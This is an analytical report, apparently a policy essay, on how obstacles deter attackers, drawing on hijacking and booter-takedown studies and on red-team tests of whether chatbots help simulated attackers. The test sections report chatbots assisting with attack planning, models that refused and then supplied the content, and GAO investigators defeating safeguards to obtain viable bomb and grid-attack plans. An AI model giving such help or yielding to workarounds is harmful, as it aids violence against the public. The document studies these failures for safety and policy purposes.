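### Which hijackers gave up

In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) separated terrorists from other hijackers, many of whom wanted a ransom or transport to Cuba. They measured the days between successive hijacking attempts, using 826 attempts from 1947 to 1985. They then estimated how each policy changed the chance of a new attempt on any given day, allowing for the long-term trend and the outcomes of recent attempts.

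| Type of attempt | Number of attempts | Change in the daily chance of a new attempt after early 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% |
| From US airports | 265 | −80% |
| By non-terrorists | 700 | −63% |
| By terrorists | 123 | −47% (could be chance) |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the new measures reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but had no effect on terrorists. Their estimates do not support so sharp a contrast, because the estimated fall for terrorists was large and narrowly missed statistical significance in a group with far fewer attempts. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two groups is weak evidence, since a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

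It is also unclear which measure caused the fall in hijackings. Within about a month of the metal detectors' arrival, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and American airports had to station police at passenger checkpoints. No statistical method can separate the effects of changes that came so close together. Something in those weeks does seem to have reduced hijackings, because the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with later dates. An order for tighter passenger screening a year earlier had not reduced hijackings from American airports.

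The economist William Landes, whose work Dugan and colleagues describe, projected the earlier pattern forward and estimated that without these measures, the United States would have had 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place. Hijackings later increased again, with 20 attempts on flights from American airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983.

Someone who hijacks a plane to get to Cuba is a fixed-goal attacker, and a kidnapping would not get them there. After Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, the daily chance of a new attempt to divert a flight there fell by about a third, before any metal detectors were in place. A terrorist group that wants hostages and publicity can get both without hijacking a plane. The two hijacking studies are therefore compatible, but Dugan and colleagues counted only hijackings, so they could not tell what anyone did instead.

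Blocking a method can also stop people from copying it. Dugan and colleagues found that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of successes, but not after a cluster of attempts when failures were counted too. They cite Robert Holden's earlier estimate that between 1968 and 1972 each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two more attempts, typically about six weeks later. A safeguard that makes most attempts fail could therefore prevent more attacks than it blocks directly. This matters for disruption-seekers who imitate attackers they admire, although some may admire an attacker who failed.

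### Displacement in ordinary crime prevention

Many more cases come from crime-prevention projects. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that reduced opportunities for crime, for example with better locks or street lighting. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects, such as whether burglary had risen in the next neighbourhood.

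Crime had moved in 26% of these checks. In 27%, crime had also fallen somewhere the project did not cover. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, and it can happen when offenders do not know exactly where the new protection ends. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the amount of crime that moved nearby with the amount prevented, and usually less crime moved than was prevented.

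These percentages are the share of studies in which researchers detected a shift, and they don't measure its size. The review is good evidence against the belief that offenders always switch. Like Hesseling's older review, it is weaker evidence about people who would be just as satisfied with a different crime in a different city.

### Closing booters

Booters rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with so much internet traffic that it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20 and requires no technical skill. Customers mostly use booters to knock opponents out of online games, and some teenagers use them to disrupt online school exams. Like many casual misusers of AI, these customers are young and impulsive, and depend on someone else's tool. But many have a particular victim in mind, so not all of them are seeking general disruption.

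Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), examined what happened when police acted against these services. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured computers, which amplify it and send it on to the victim. The researchers used records from decoys that look like such computers and log each victim a booter tries to attack. They then modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 as

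$$\log E[y_t] = a + bt + s_t + \sum_i c_iD_{i,t}$$

where $E[y_t]$ is the expected number of attacks in week $t$, $b$ is the long-term trend and $s_t$ is the usual effect of the time of year. $D_{i,t}$ is 1 during the weeks after event $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $c_i$ measures how far attacks fell below the expected level. For the FBI's seizures in December 2018, $c_i$ was −0.393. Since $e^{-0.393}$ is about 0.68, attacks were 32% lower than expected.

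| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| UK court sentences a man linked to vDOS, a large booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of Mirai, an attack tool (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
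| FBI seizes 15 booter web addresses and arrests three operators (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

Closing many services at once seems to have worked better than closing one. After police seized Webstresser, attacks returned to their previous level within weeks as customers found other booters. The December 2018 seizures took two of the three largest booters offline. HackForums had been the main market where booters advertised and customers compared them. Its owner closed that market after a phone call from an FBI agent, and no replacement forum became as popular.

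Court cases had no consistent effect. In a follow-up study, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021), Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted 45 arrests in five police campaigns. Three of the campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the arrests, had no measurable effect on attacks. Booter operators told the researchers they rarely noticed sentences and assumed the people convicted had made avoidable mistakes.

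### How sure the booter results are

Collier and colleagues found periods when attacks fell well below the expected level, then matched each to an event in the news. A coincidental match was therefore more likely than if they had chosen the events first, because there were about a dozen candidate events in less than three years. Several of these events also overlapped. For example, within the 13 weeks after HackForums closed its market, police in a dozen countries arrested 34 people for using booters and questioned or cautioned another 101.

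The December 2018 result has a similar problem. The researchers estimated that attacks were already 40% below the expected level for the eight weeks before the FBI acted, and whatever caused that fall may have continued into the new year. Every Christmas in the data also fell within one of the five periods in the table, so there was no ordinary Christmas from which to estimate how many attacks to expect.

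Other evidence makes it more likely that the seizures had an effect. Many booters publish running totals of their attacks, and these also fell sharply right after the seizures. The effects varied plausibly between countries. Attacks on American targets fell by 49%, while those on French targets hardly changed, perhaps because French speakers had their own booters. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled while attacks in most other countries fell. Collier and colleagues think customers were taking revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

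Some operators also switched methods. In the spring of 2019, the decoys recorded little growth in attacks, but the totals that booters reported themselves kept rising. Collier and colleagues believe that booters were moving to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic directly to the victim, bypassing the decoys. A researcher with only the decoy data would have overestimated how long the seizures worked.

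### Police warning adverts

The UK's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper approach, which cost a few thousand pounds in total. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it paid Google to show adverts to people in the UK aged 16 to 24 who searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal.

Collier and colleagues used the United States, where the adverts did not appear, as a comparison. They scaled the number of attacks in each country to equal 100 in June 2016 and fitted trend lines. During 2017, the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign, the UK slope fell to −0.1, almost flat, while the US slope rose to 6.8. This is better evidence that the adverts caused the change than a before-and-after comparison within the UK, because anything that affected booters worldwide should have affected both countries.

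This is only one comparison between two countries. A British court handed down the vDOS sentence just before the adverts started, although the fall in UK attacks that followed the sentence lasted only three weeks. Attacks on British targets also stayed flat until August, two months after the adverts stopped. The warnings may have had a lingering effect, or something else may have contributed. When police ran similar adverts in other European countries, the short-term results were mixed.

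Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked by putting off newcomers, since regular customers already know where to go and don't need to search. An officer from the National Crime Agency explained that the adverts reach people when they are first forming the intention and are not thinking about the police. Most customers buy only a few attacks before losing interest, so attacks should have fallen steeply if the adverts had stopped every newcomer. Attacks stayed flat instead, which suggests that the adverts deterred only enough people to cancel out the growth.

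Many customers believed that booting was legal or that nobody cared about it, and the warning adverts contradicted that belief. The adverts probably did not make people fear prison. A disruption-seeker who wants to cause serious harm already knows that it is illegal and would learn nothing new from a similar warning, though it might unsettle someone who had assumed that nobody was watching.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

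On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then in operation. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police and could see who tried to visit the seized sites. They found that 25 of the 48 booters came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. But the new sites received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though most had nearly identical names.

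The number of attacks recovered much faster than the number of visits. Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20% to 40% worldwide, for about six weeks at most. They used four sources of data and the same kind of model as the 2019 study. The table gives approximate weekly totals, the model's estimate of the seizures' effect after adjusting for trend and time of year, and the equivalent estimate for the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures.

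| Source of data | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Effect of December 2022 seizures | Effect of Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% | +24% (could be chance) |
| Netscout, a security company (bounced attacks) | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% | −9% (could be chance) |

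In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021 as they did after the seizures. The estimates are also imprecise. For the Hopscotch decoys, the effect of the seizures could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 62%. The main evidence that the seizures mattered is that all four sources show a clear fall in 2022, compared with only two in 2021. Vu and colleagues accept that their figures probably combine the effects of police action and the season, and so describe them as an upper limit.

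In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, half within 42 hours, and no source shows a clear fall in attacks. The operators had learned to prepare, and the nine booters seized twice typically reopened one hour after registering a new address.

The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which let people register and then showed them a warning. These sites drew 7,001 visits over two months, but were mostly inactive within about a week of their busiest day. In the longer term, they may help by making customers unsure whether a new booter is genuine. On HackForums, some members warned others about the fakes, and the belief that booting is legal was much less common than five years earlier.

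### Casual and committed attackers

Small obstacles seem to make many casual users give up. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal until PayPal closed the booter's accounts. Only 11% switched to Bitcoin. This is some of the best evidence of attrition because it follows individual customers. However, some of the other 89% may have moved to a booter that still accepted PayPal.

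The visitors to the seized sites also seem to have been easy to discourage. Vu and colleagues recorded roughly 653,000 internet addresses, 75% of which visited only one of the seized booters. Only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy, a basic way to hide one's location. *Taking Down Booters*, a post by the researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes the typical customer as young and inexperienced. But the researchers could not see visits to booters that the police had not seized, so some of these people may have switched to those immediately.

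Attacks recovered within six weeks, even though so many people had apparently given up. One reason is that the two largest booters, which carried out more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures. Most of the recovery, however, came from small new services. Another reason is probably the constant turnover of customers. Someone who becomes curious about booters in February may never have heard of a seizure in December, so each new group of casual users has to meet an obstacle of its own to be deterred.

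AI safeguards have an advantage over police raids because they work continuously. A refusal that a company builds into its model stops people every day, as a metal detector does, while a raid or an advertising campaign works for a while and then needs repeating. The easiest lesson to borrow from the booter studies may be the timing of the adverts, since an AI company can also show a warning when someone first asks for help with something harmful.

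Committed people responded differently. About half of the booter operators quit after the first round of seizures in 2022, but none of those whose sites were seized in the second round did. This fits the expectation that people who persist past one obstacle are more determined, and it means the share who quit at the first obstacle is a poor guide to the share who will quit at the second. One operator, however, left after the 2018 seizures because the work was tedious and no longer seemed worth the risk.

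Whether one service is closed or many are also matters for AI, since users can easily switch chatbots. A refusal by one company resembles the Webstresser seizure, while refusals by all the leading companies might have an effect more like the December 2018 seizures. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas police could take a booter offline, at least for a day.

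None of these studies specifically followed people seeking general disruption. The terrorists mostly had political aims, and many booter customers had a grudge against a particular player. The booter studies also counted only denial-of-service attacks, so they would have missed a bored teenager who lost access to his booter and made a hoax emergency call instead.

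## Tests of how AI models respond to people planning harm

Refusals can stop attackers only if models refuse reliably. Since late 2025, several organisations have tested this by posing as people planning violence.

### Who the testers pretended to be

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios. The scenarios copied real kinds of attack, such as school shootings, knife attacks and synagogue bombings, and the researchers included clues such as racist remarks and incel slang, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports more than 700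 responses in total, or about four for each chatbot in each scenario.

*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorism online, reports tests of 27 models using almost 2,500 questions drawn from real terrorist uses of AI. The testers asked each question once, in isolation, and did not argue with refusals. They counted an answer as usable help only if it went beyond what a web search easily finds.

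*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, describes a covert test in spring 2026. Investigators chose the four most-used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned each a scenario involving either a homemade bomb meant to kill many people or an attack on the power grid. When a chatbot refused, the investigators kept trying.

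The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark covers an earlier stage, when someone is angry or curious about extremism but may have no plan. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the chatbot. A panel checks whether the scenarios are realistic, and its members include people who help extremists leave their movements (Windeler and Rice, *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*). Rice told Jankowicz (2026, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*) that the 11 chatbots faced two kinds of conversation. In one, the user looks for information, and the chatbot has to recognize when to hold back. In the other, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it more extreme.

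| Test | Simulated user | Length of exchange | What the testers judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN | A 13-year-old boy who shows signs of hatred | A few questions | Whether each response helped with an attack or discouraged it |
| Tech Against Terrorism | A terrorist, sometimes with a harmless cover story | One question | Whether the model refused, and whether its help went beyond a web search |
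| GAO | An attacker planning a bombing or an attack on the grid | Up to 12 hours, with new attempts after each refusal | Whether the resulting plan was viable |
| Elevate | Someone with a grievance or an interest in extremism | A long conversation | Whether most judges thought the chatbot had failed |

None of these simulated users was quite seeking general disruption. CCDH's boys had a particular kind of attack in mind. GAO's investigators came closer, because they let the chatbots fill in much of the plan, including the exact location. But each chatbot was given only one scenario, so the test could not show what happens when someone who can't get help with a bombing asks about something else.

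### Asking once and asking again

Security Management reports that eight of the ten chatbots in the CCDH test helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than they helped, and only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, in 76% of its responses. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence seven times.

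Models did somewhat better on single questions. Tech Against Terrorism counted 57% of responses as full refusals and about a third as usable help. In 15% of responses, the model began by refusing but then supplied the content, so judging replies by their opening words would make the models seem much safer than they were. The average includes two open-weight models that had been deliberately modified to remove their refusals, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Without them, the refusal rate would be about 61%, assuming every model got the same number of questions.

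GAO reports that the safeguards on all four chatbots responded to its investigators, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. In each case, the investigators used well-known methods to get past the safeguards and had a plan in under 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged all four viable.

The GAO result is alarming, but it rests on only four attempts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that investigators tested each chatbot once and did not reveal which one produced which plan. If such attempts worked only half the time, all four would still succeed in about one of every 16 tests like this one.

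Claude ranked among the safest models in both Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark and the CCDH test, but GAO obtained a plan from it too. A model that reliably refuses plain requests can still comply when someone persists and knows common ways to get around refusals.

GAO's test cannot show how many people would persist, because its investigators had no reason to give up. A teenager whose account is suspended on the first evening might lose interest, as many booter customers seem to have done when paying became inconvenient. The responses to Tech Against Terrorism's single questions are better evidence about impulsive people, and they suggest that many would get some help before meeting any obstacle.

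Longer conversations also seem to weaken safeguards. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026), Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan analysed about 1,800 responses from ten chatbots to antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant messages, rating each from 1 (lowest risk) to 5. Mainstream chatbots averaged 1.6 at the start of a conversation and 2.1 at the end. Scores barely changed as the simulated user moved from extreme ideas toward harmful action, although safeguards should become stricter at that point.

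The companies mostly told GAO that they keep improving their safeguards. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) quotes Google's objection that the investigators used earlier models. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, but did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. All four companies told GAO they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring. That may well be true, but no one has repeated GAO's test to measure how much the changes helped.

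A larger run of Tech Against Terrorism's test in October 2026 covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* attributes the failures to models with their refusals removed, and adds that the original versions had declined such requests. If so, the figure is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots and does not show a decline since July.

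### Mass-casualty weapons and ordinary violence

How often the models refused depended heavily on the weapon. In Tech Against Terrorism's July test, they refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and how to get firearms.

Some of this difference makes sense, because refusing to help with the most destructive weapons limits the harm one attacker can do. Most people also already know how to use a knife, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss knives does little to hinder an attacker. Help with choosing a time and place could matter more, since the attacker may not have worked those out.

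The low figure for improvised chemical weapons is harder to defend, because such a weapon could hurt many more people than a knife. It suggests companies have trained their models to recognise the most familiar dangers, which are not always the worst. Tech Against Terrorism draws a similar conclusion and wants developers to extend refusals "beyond the most recognisable threats". It also warns against using a refusal rate as a safety rating, since one detailed answer about a weapon that could kill hundreds matters more than many vague answers about fighting.

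The 80% figure overstates even the strongest protection in these tests. GAO got its two bomb plans from chatbots that had at first resisted. Safeguards therefore probably limit harm much better when people ask once and give up than when they keep trying. Protection also varies by company. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, found that the cost of defeating safeguards on the most dangerous subjects differed more than a hundredfold between leading models.

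### Changing the model and changing the plan

Any attacker can try another model after a refusal, but someone seeking general disruption can also ask about a different attack. The July refusal rates give a rough idea of how much this extra option helps.

The table shows the chance that someone who picks models at random gets at least one response that is not a full refusal. The calculation uses refusal rates of 80% for explosives and one third for edged weapons, with each model's refusal independent of the others.

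| What the person asks | Number of models tried | Chance of at least one response that is not a full refusal |
|---|---|---|
| About explosives only | 1 | 20% |
| About explosives only | 3 | 49% |
| About explosives, then edged weapons | 1 | 73% |
| About explosives, then edged weapons | 3 | 98% |

In this example, changing the plan once helps a misuser more than taking the original plan to two more models. The refusal still has some benefit, because the new attack is less destructive, but a misuser who would be content with either attack loses very little.

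These percentages are only illustrative. Models tend to refuse the same questions, so trying several is less useful than the table implies. Also, although 43% of all responses were not full refusals, only about a third gave usable help. On the other hand, an attacker doesn't have to pick models at random. People can share the names of permissive ones, and a disruption-seeker in an online group may hear about them without searching.

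One permissive chatbot can undermine much of the protection that more careful ones provide. Dukić and colleagues collected 180 responses from Arya, a chatbot made by the fringe platform Gab, and rated 162 of them as high risk, compared with one in 30 responses from mainstream chatbots. The study was about radicalisation, so a high-risk rating does not necessarily mean that Arya gave any help with weapons. But the difference shows that the average for mainstream chatbots is a poor guide to what a person can find by trying others.

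If someone planning harm is willing to try several models, making one stricter does little to stop them when it already refuses nearly everything dangerous. The improvement has to come from the models that refuse least. For someone acting on impulse, the safeguards that matter are those of the chatbot already on their phone. A benchmark that gives 27 models equal weight may therefore misjudge the danger from impulsive people, who mostly use a handful of popular models.

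### Does it matter if the information is public?

GAO is concerned that the chatbots turned the information it obtained into viable plans within hours, rather than weeks or months. It accepts that the information itself "wasn't new", which is consistent with a common objection to these tests, that a determined person could find the same material with a search engine.

The time a chatbot saves matters most when the user would otherwise lose interest. Suppose half of those still planning an attack give up each week. About 95% would still be planning after 12 hours, but only about 6% after four weeks. Clymer and colleagues' estimate of misuse risk also relies on delay causing people to give up. A chatbot removes that delay if it does weeks of reading in an evening.

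This argument is weaker for committed attackers, who would do the reading anyway. It also covers only the planning. An attacker still has to buy materials, build a device and go through with the attack, and a chatbot may not speed up those steps nearly as much. "Weeks or months" is GAO's judgement, because its test had no comparison group of people planning without AI.

In February 2026, the safety company Alice ran tests in which testers imitated a lone individual. According to a GNET article based on these tests, dangerous information is often already online, but people lack a "bridge" between having it and being able to act on it. Unlike a web page, a chatbot can explain a confusing passage or help someone work out why a step failed.

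Such coaching could also help someone seeking disruption switch to an unfamiliar method, so it is less reassuring that each method was already public.

Tech Against Terrorism's scoring partly answers the objection because it excluded help that a web search would easily provide. But an answer can be better than a search result and still fall far short of what an attack requires. GAO's plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro reports that one showed roads in the wrong places, and that in another case high walls would have made the targets hard to see. The investigators noticed these errors partly by visiting the sites. A careful attacker could do the same, but one who didn't might fail because of the errors.

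### Actors and real attackers

The people in these tests were acting, and it is hard to know how closely they resembled real attackers. CCDH's clues made the danger unusually obvious, which makes it harder to excuse the chatbots that helped. But real attackers may say less about their hatred, and a chatbot that does well with an openly hateful user may miss a guarded one. CBS News reports that some prompts in Tech Against Terrorism's October run opened by stating plainly that the user was a terrorist who intended mass harm, which made them an easy test for a model to pass.

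Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes the CCDH findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. That seems fair, because each chatbot gave only about 70 responses to the same 18 scenarios. The difference between Perplexity's 100% and Meta AI's 97% could easily be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between those two and Claude.

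Test results may also depend on how testers reach a model. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which ran its own audit of four major chatbots, explains that a company can offer the same model through a developer interface and a public chat window, with different filters on each. A model that gives a developer a dangerous answer might not give it to a teenager using the app.

None of these tests measured whether anyone became more dangerous. They evaluated chatbots' responses, not changes in people's behaviour, as *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* points out about the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study. Attackers do consult chatbots. ICCT has identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, but that count does not show how many would have failed without AI.

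The two studies of radicalisation may also apply poorly to people who seek general disruption. Dukić and colleagues used three established forms of hatred, and Elevate's scenarios centre on violent extremism and ideological grievances. Elevate includes users who glorify terrorist attacks, who could resemble the fans of mass killers in the True Crime Community. But someone who hates everyone equally, or who only wants to impress a chat group, might give a chatbot fewer of the signs covered in these studies.

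### The cost of refusing innocent users

Neither the CCDH test nor Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark rewarded helpful answers to harmless users, so a model that refused every question would have done extremely well on both, despite being useless. Harmless users include hunters asking about rifles, novelists asking how a character might plan a bombing, and angry people saying violent things they do not mean. The tests therefore measure how often models help people planning harm, but not how many harmless users a stricter model would turn away.

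Elevate's makers faced this problem because many people who bring a grievance to a chatbot are only venting. Rice told Jankowicz that experts disagreed about what counts as harm at this early stage, both while designing the criteria and while judging conversations. For that reason, failing a chatbot required only a majority of judges, not a unanimous vote. The method is reasonable, but a failure in Elevate can be a matter of opinion, unlike a failure where a chatbot provides a working bomb recipe.

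The three-route model can help to compare the costs. Suppose $n_a$ attackers and $n_i$ innocent users ask the same kind of question, and a refusal costs each innocent user $c$. If a refusal really closes the route, refusing everyone is worthwhile when

$$n_a\left[(h_1-h_2)+q\,h_2\right] > n_i\,c$$

where, as before, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the expected harms of the blocked route and the next best one, and $q$ is the share of attackers who give up.

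This example assumes that there is one attacker for every 100,000 innocent users and that attackers who are refused always try the next route. If the blocked route would cause 10,000 units of harm and the next would cause 100, refusing is worthwhile as long as it harms each innocent user by less than 0.099 units. If the routes would cause 100 and 99 units, the limit is 0.00001 units, which is 9,900 times lower. If half the attackers give up when refused, the second limit is only about 200 times lower than the first.

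This argument supports strict refusals on weapons that could kill thousands, especially as few innocent people need detailed help with them. It is much weaker as a reason to refuse every question about knives or guns, because many people ask those for ordinary reasons and someone seeking disruption can easily ask something else. That judgement could change if refusals lead some misusers to give up, but none of these tests measured that.

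A chatbot could refuse users who reveal a harmful purpose without inconveniencing many others, since few innocent people sound like CCDH's simulated boys. Models already take a stated purpose into account, but not always in a useful way. When Tech Against Terrorism's testers gave a harmless reason for an otherwise identical request, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Considering the stated purpose lets a model help honest researchers, but it can also lead the model to help people who lie about their intentions.

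A model can offer help while refusing a request. Claude often added details of a suicide prevention or crisis helpline when it refused CCDH's testers, according to Security Management, and Dukić and colleagues want companies to build more responses like this. An offer of help is less insulting than a bare refusal to someone only venting. It might also reach an attacker who acts out of despair, though probably not one who is asking on behalf of an audience.

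## Case histories of attackers, before and after chatbots

People who pose as attackers in tests never have to build anything or hurt anyone. Case histories of real attackers show what the attackers wanted and where their plans broke down. One of the most instructive cases ended long before chatbots could have helped.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that tried to bring on the end of the world. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to set off the coming apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) recounts that after the group failed to win seats in parliament, it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device for causing earthquakes. It had thousands of followers, plenty of money and members with science degrees.

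*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines how the group of that name developed its weapons. The research included long interviews with key members, some on death row, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Aum's biological programme failed, and none of its attempts to spread germs or toxins is known to have killed anyone. Its chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, which Aum used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack also injured thousands.

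When Danzig presented the study, he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" that people get from working in a laboratory, while someone with the right training can make a chemical agent by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Aum's leaders were willing to kill far more people than they did, so lack of skill limited the harm more than lack of will. Danzig and colleagues found that the group kept working through failures and accidents before it had any successes. Aum therefore behaved like the attacker in the three-route model who never gives up. When its biological weapons failed, it could still turn to chemical ones, and the result was terrible but far less deadly than a successful epidemic. Defenders hope for the same benefit from closing the worst route, though in Aum's case the difficulty of biology closed it.

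Aum was limited by its strict hierarchy as well as by its members' skill. According to Danzig and colleagues, the hierarchy made it easy to start and fund ambitious projects but hard to judge honestly whether they were working. A capable chatbot might have helped Aum's biologists understand their mistakes, but telling Asahara about them would have been no safer.

Aum's two deadliest attacks also had narrower purposes than its desire for an apocalypse suggests. In Matsumoto, it wanted to kill judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. Asahara ordered the subway attack because he expected a police raid and hoped to disrupt it.

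### How rare the wish for total destruction is

Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "existential terrorism" for attempts to wipe out humanity or cause civilisation to collapse. They find that few groups have wanted this and that those groups' ambitions have vastly exceeded their abilities. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* likewise calls the motivation "by no means common among terrorists". Its example is RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally minded revolutionaries. Recruits reported the plan to the authorities before anyone carried it out.

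RISE shows why Kallenborn and Ackerman are partly reassured by how rare such groups are. They think at least a handful of the eight billion people alive almost certainly want to end the world, because of despair, delusion or an unusual belief system. But one person would struggle to do it alone, and a group needs members who all share the wish. They doubt that thrill-seeking, romance or family loyalty would bring such a group together, which leaves ideology as the reason to join.

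Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that could do so. The first is the belief, which Aum held, that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. The second is an extreme environmentalism that sees humanity as a disease of the planet. The third is a form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, from which someone could conclude that ending all life would be a kindness. They knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted the third.

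In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) imagines a world in which everyone has a doomsday button. Pressing it would cause human extinction, so a person would have to be willing to die and also want everyone else to die. That rules out most governments and political terrorists, including suicide bombers, who usually die for a group they hope will survive.

Torres is less reassured by this than Kallenborn and Ackerman. He thinks people with private grievances may be the most numerous type of potential world-destroyer, and gives the example of the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999. They killed 13 people, but their largest bombs, planted in a cafeteria with 488 students in it, failed to explode. Torres thinks it plausible that the two would have pressed a doomsday button if they'd had one.

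That is speculation, since wanting revenge on one's school is very different from wanting everyone dead. Most of the motives of disruption-seekers also seem to be reasons not to press the button. Someone who acts for clout needs an audience afterwards, and someone who enjoys cruelty needs victims who can suffer. People who hope to rebuild after a collapse need a few survivors, although they might accept billions of deaths. Despair comes closest to meeting Torres's two conditions, but most people in despair don't want to harm anyone.

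The dispute is mainly about how many people will be able to cause such a disaster. If a share $p$ of people would do it given the chance, and $N$ people have the means, the probability that at least one of those $N$ people is willing is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

The rarity of willing attackers keeps the risk low only while few people have the means to attack. Suppose that one person in ten million would attack if able. The chance that at least one person with the means would attack is about 0.01% if 1,000 people have the means, and about 63% if ten million do.

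The formula assumes that ability and willingness are unrelated, which is probably too pessimistic at present. Learning to work with dangerous pathogens takes years of training alongside colleagues, and somebody who wants to kill everyone may drop out or attract attention. An AI model that could replace much of that training would weaken this protection. It could also replace some of the collaborators whom Kallenborn and Ackerman expect someone trying to destroy the world to need. They list AI among the developments that may considerably lower the barriers to existential terrorism, though they judge such terrorism extremely unlikely at present.

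### Lapsus$

The hacking group Lapsus$ did much less harm than Aum but had far fewer resources. Its victims included Microsoft, Samsung and the chipmaker Nvidia. In April 2022 the group had eight to ten known members, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. By some accounts they came from two earlier groups, one of which specialised in swatting and hijacking phone numbers.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Lapsus$ and similar groups relied mostly on well-known tools and tricks. They bought stolen passwords, fooled employees and took over phone numbers to receive login codes. Some members also posed as police and sent companies fake emergency requests for people's private data.

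Lapsus$ said publicly that it wanted only money, but its behaviour often did not fit that claim. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence that anyone had paid the group a ransom, although other experts said some victims had. In one case, the hackers threatened to publish a company's data unless it removed a limit on using its products to mine cryptocurrency. They also stole and deleted 50 terabytes of data from a government agency outside the United States, including a COVID-19 database. Online chats suggest anger about Brazil's pandemic policies may have led them to attack its health ministry.

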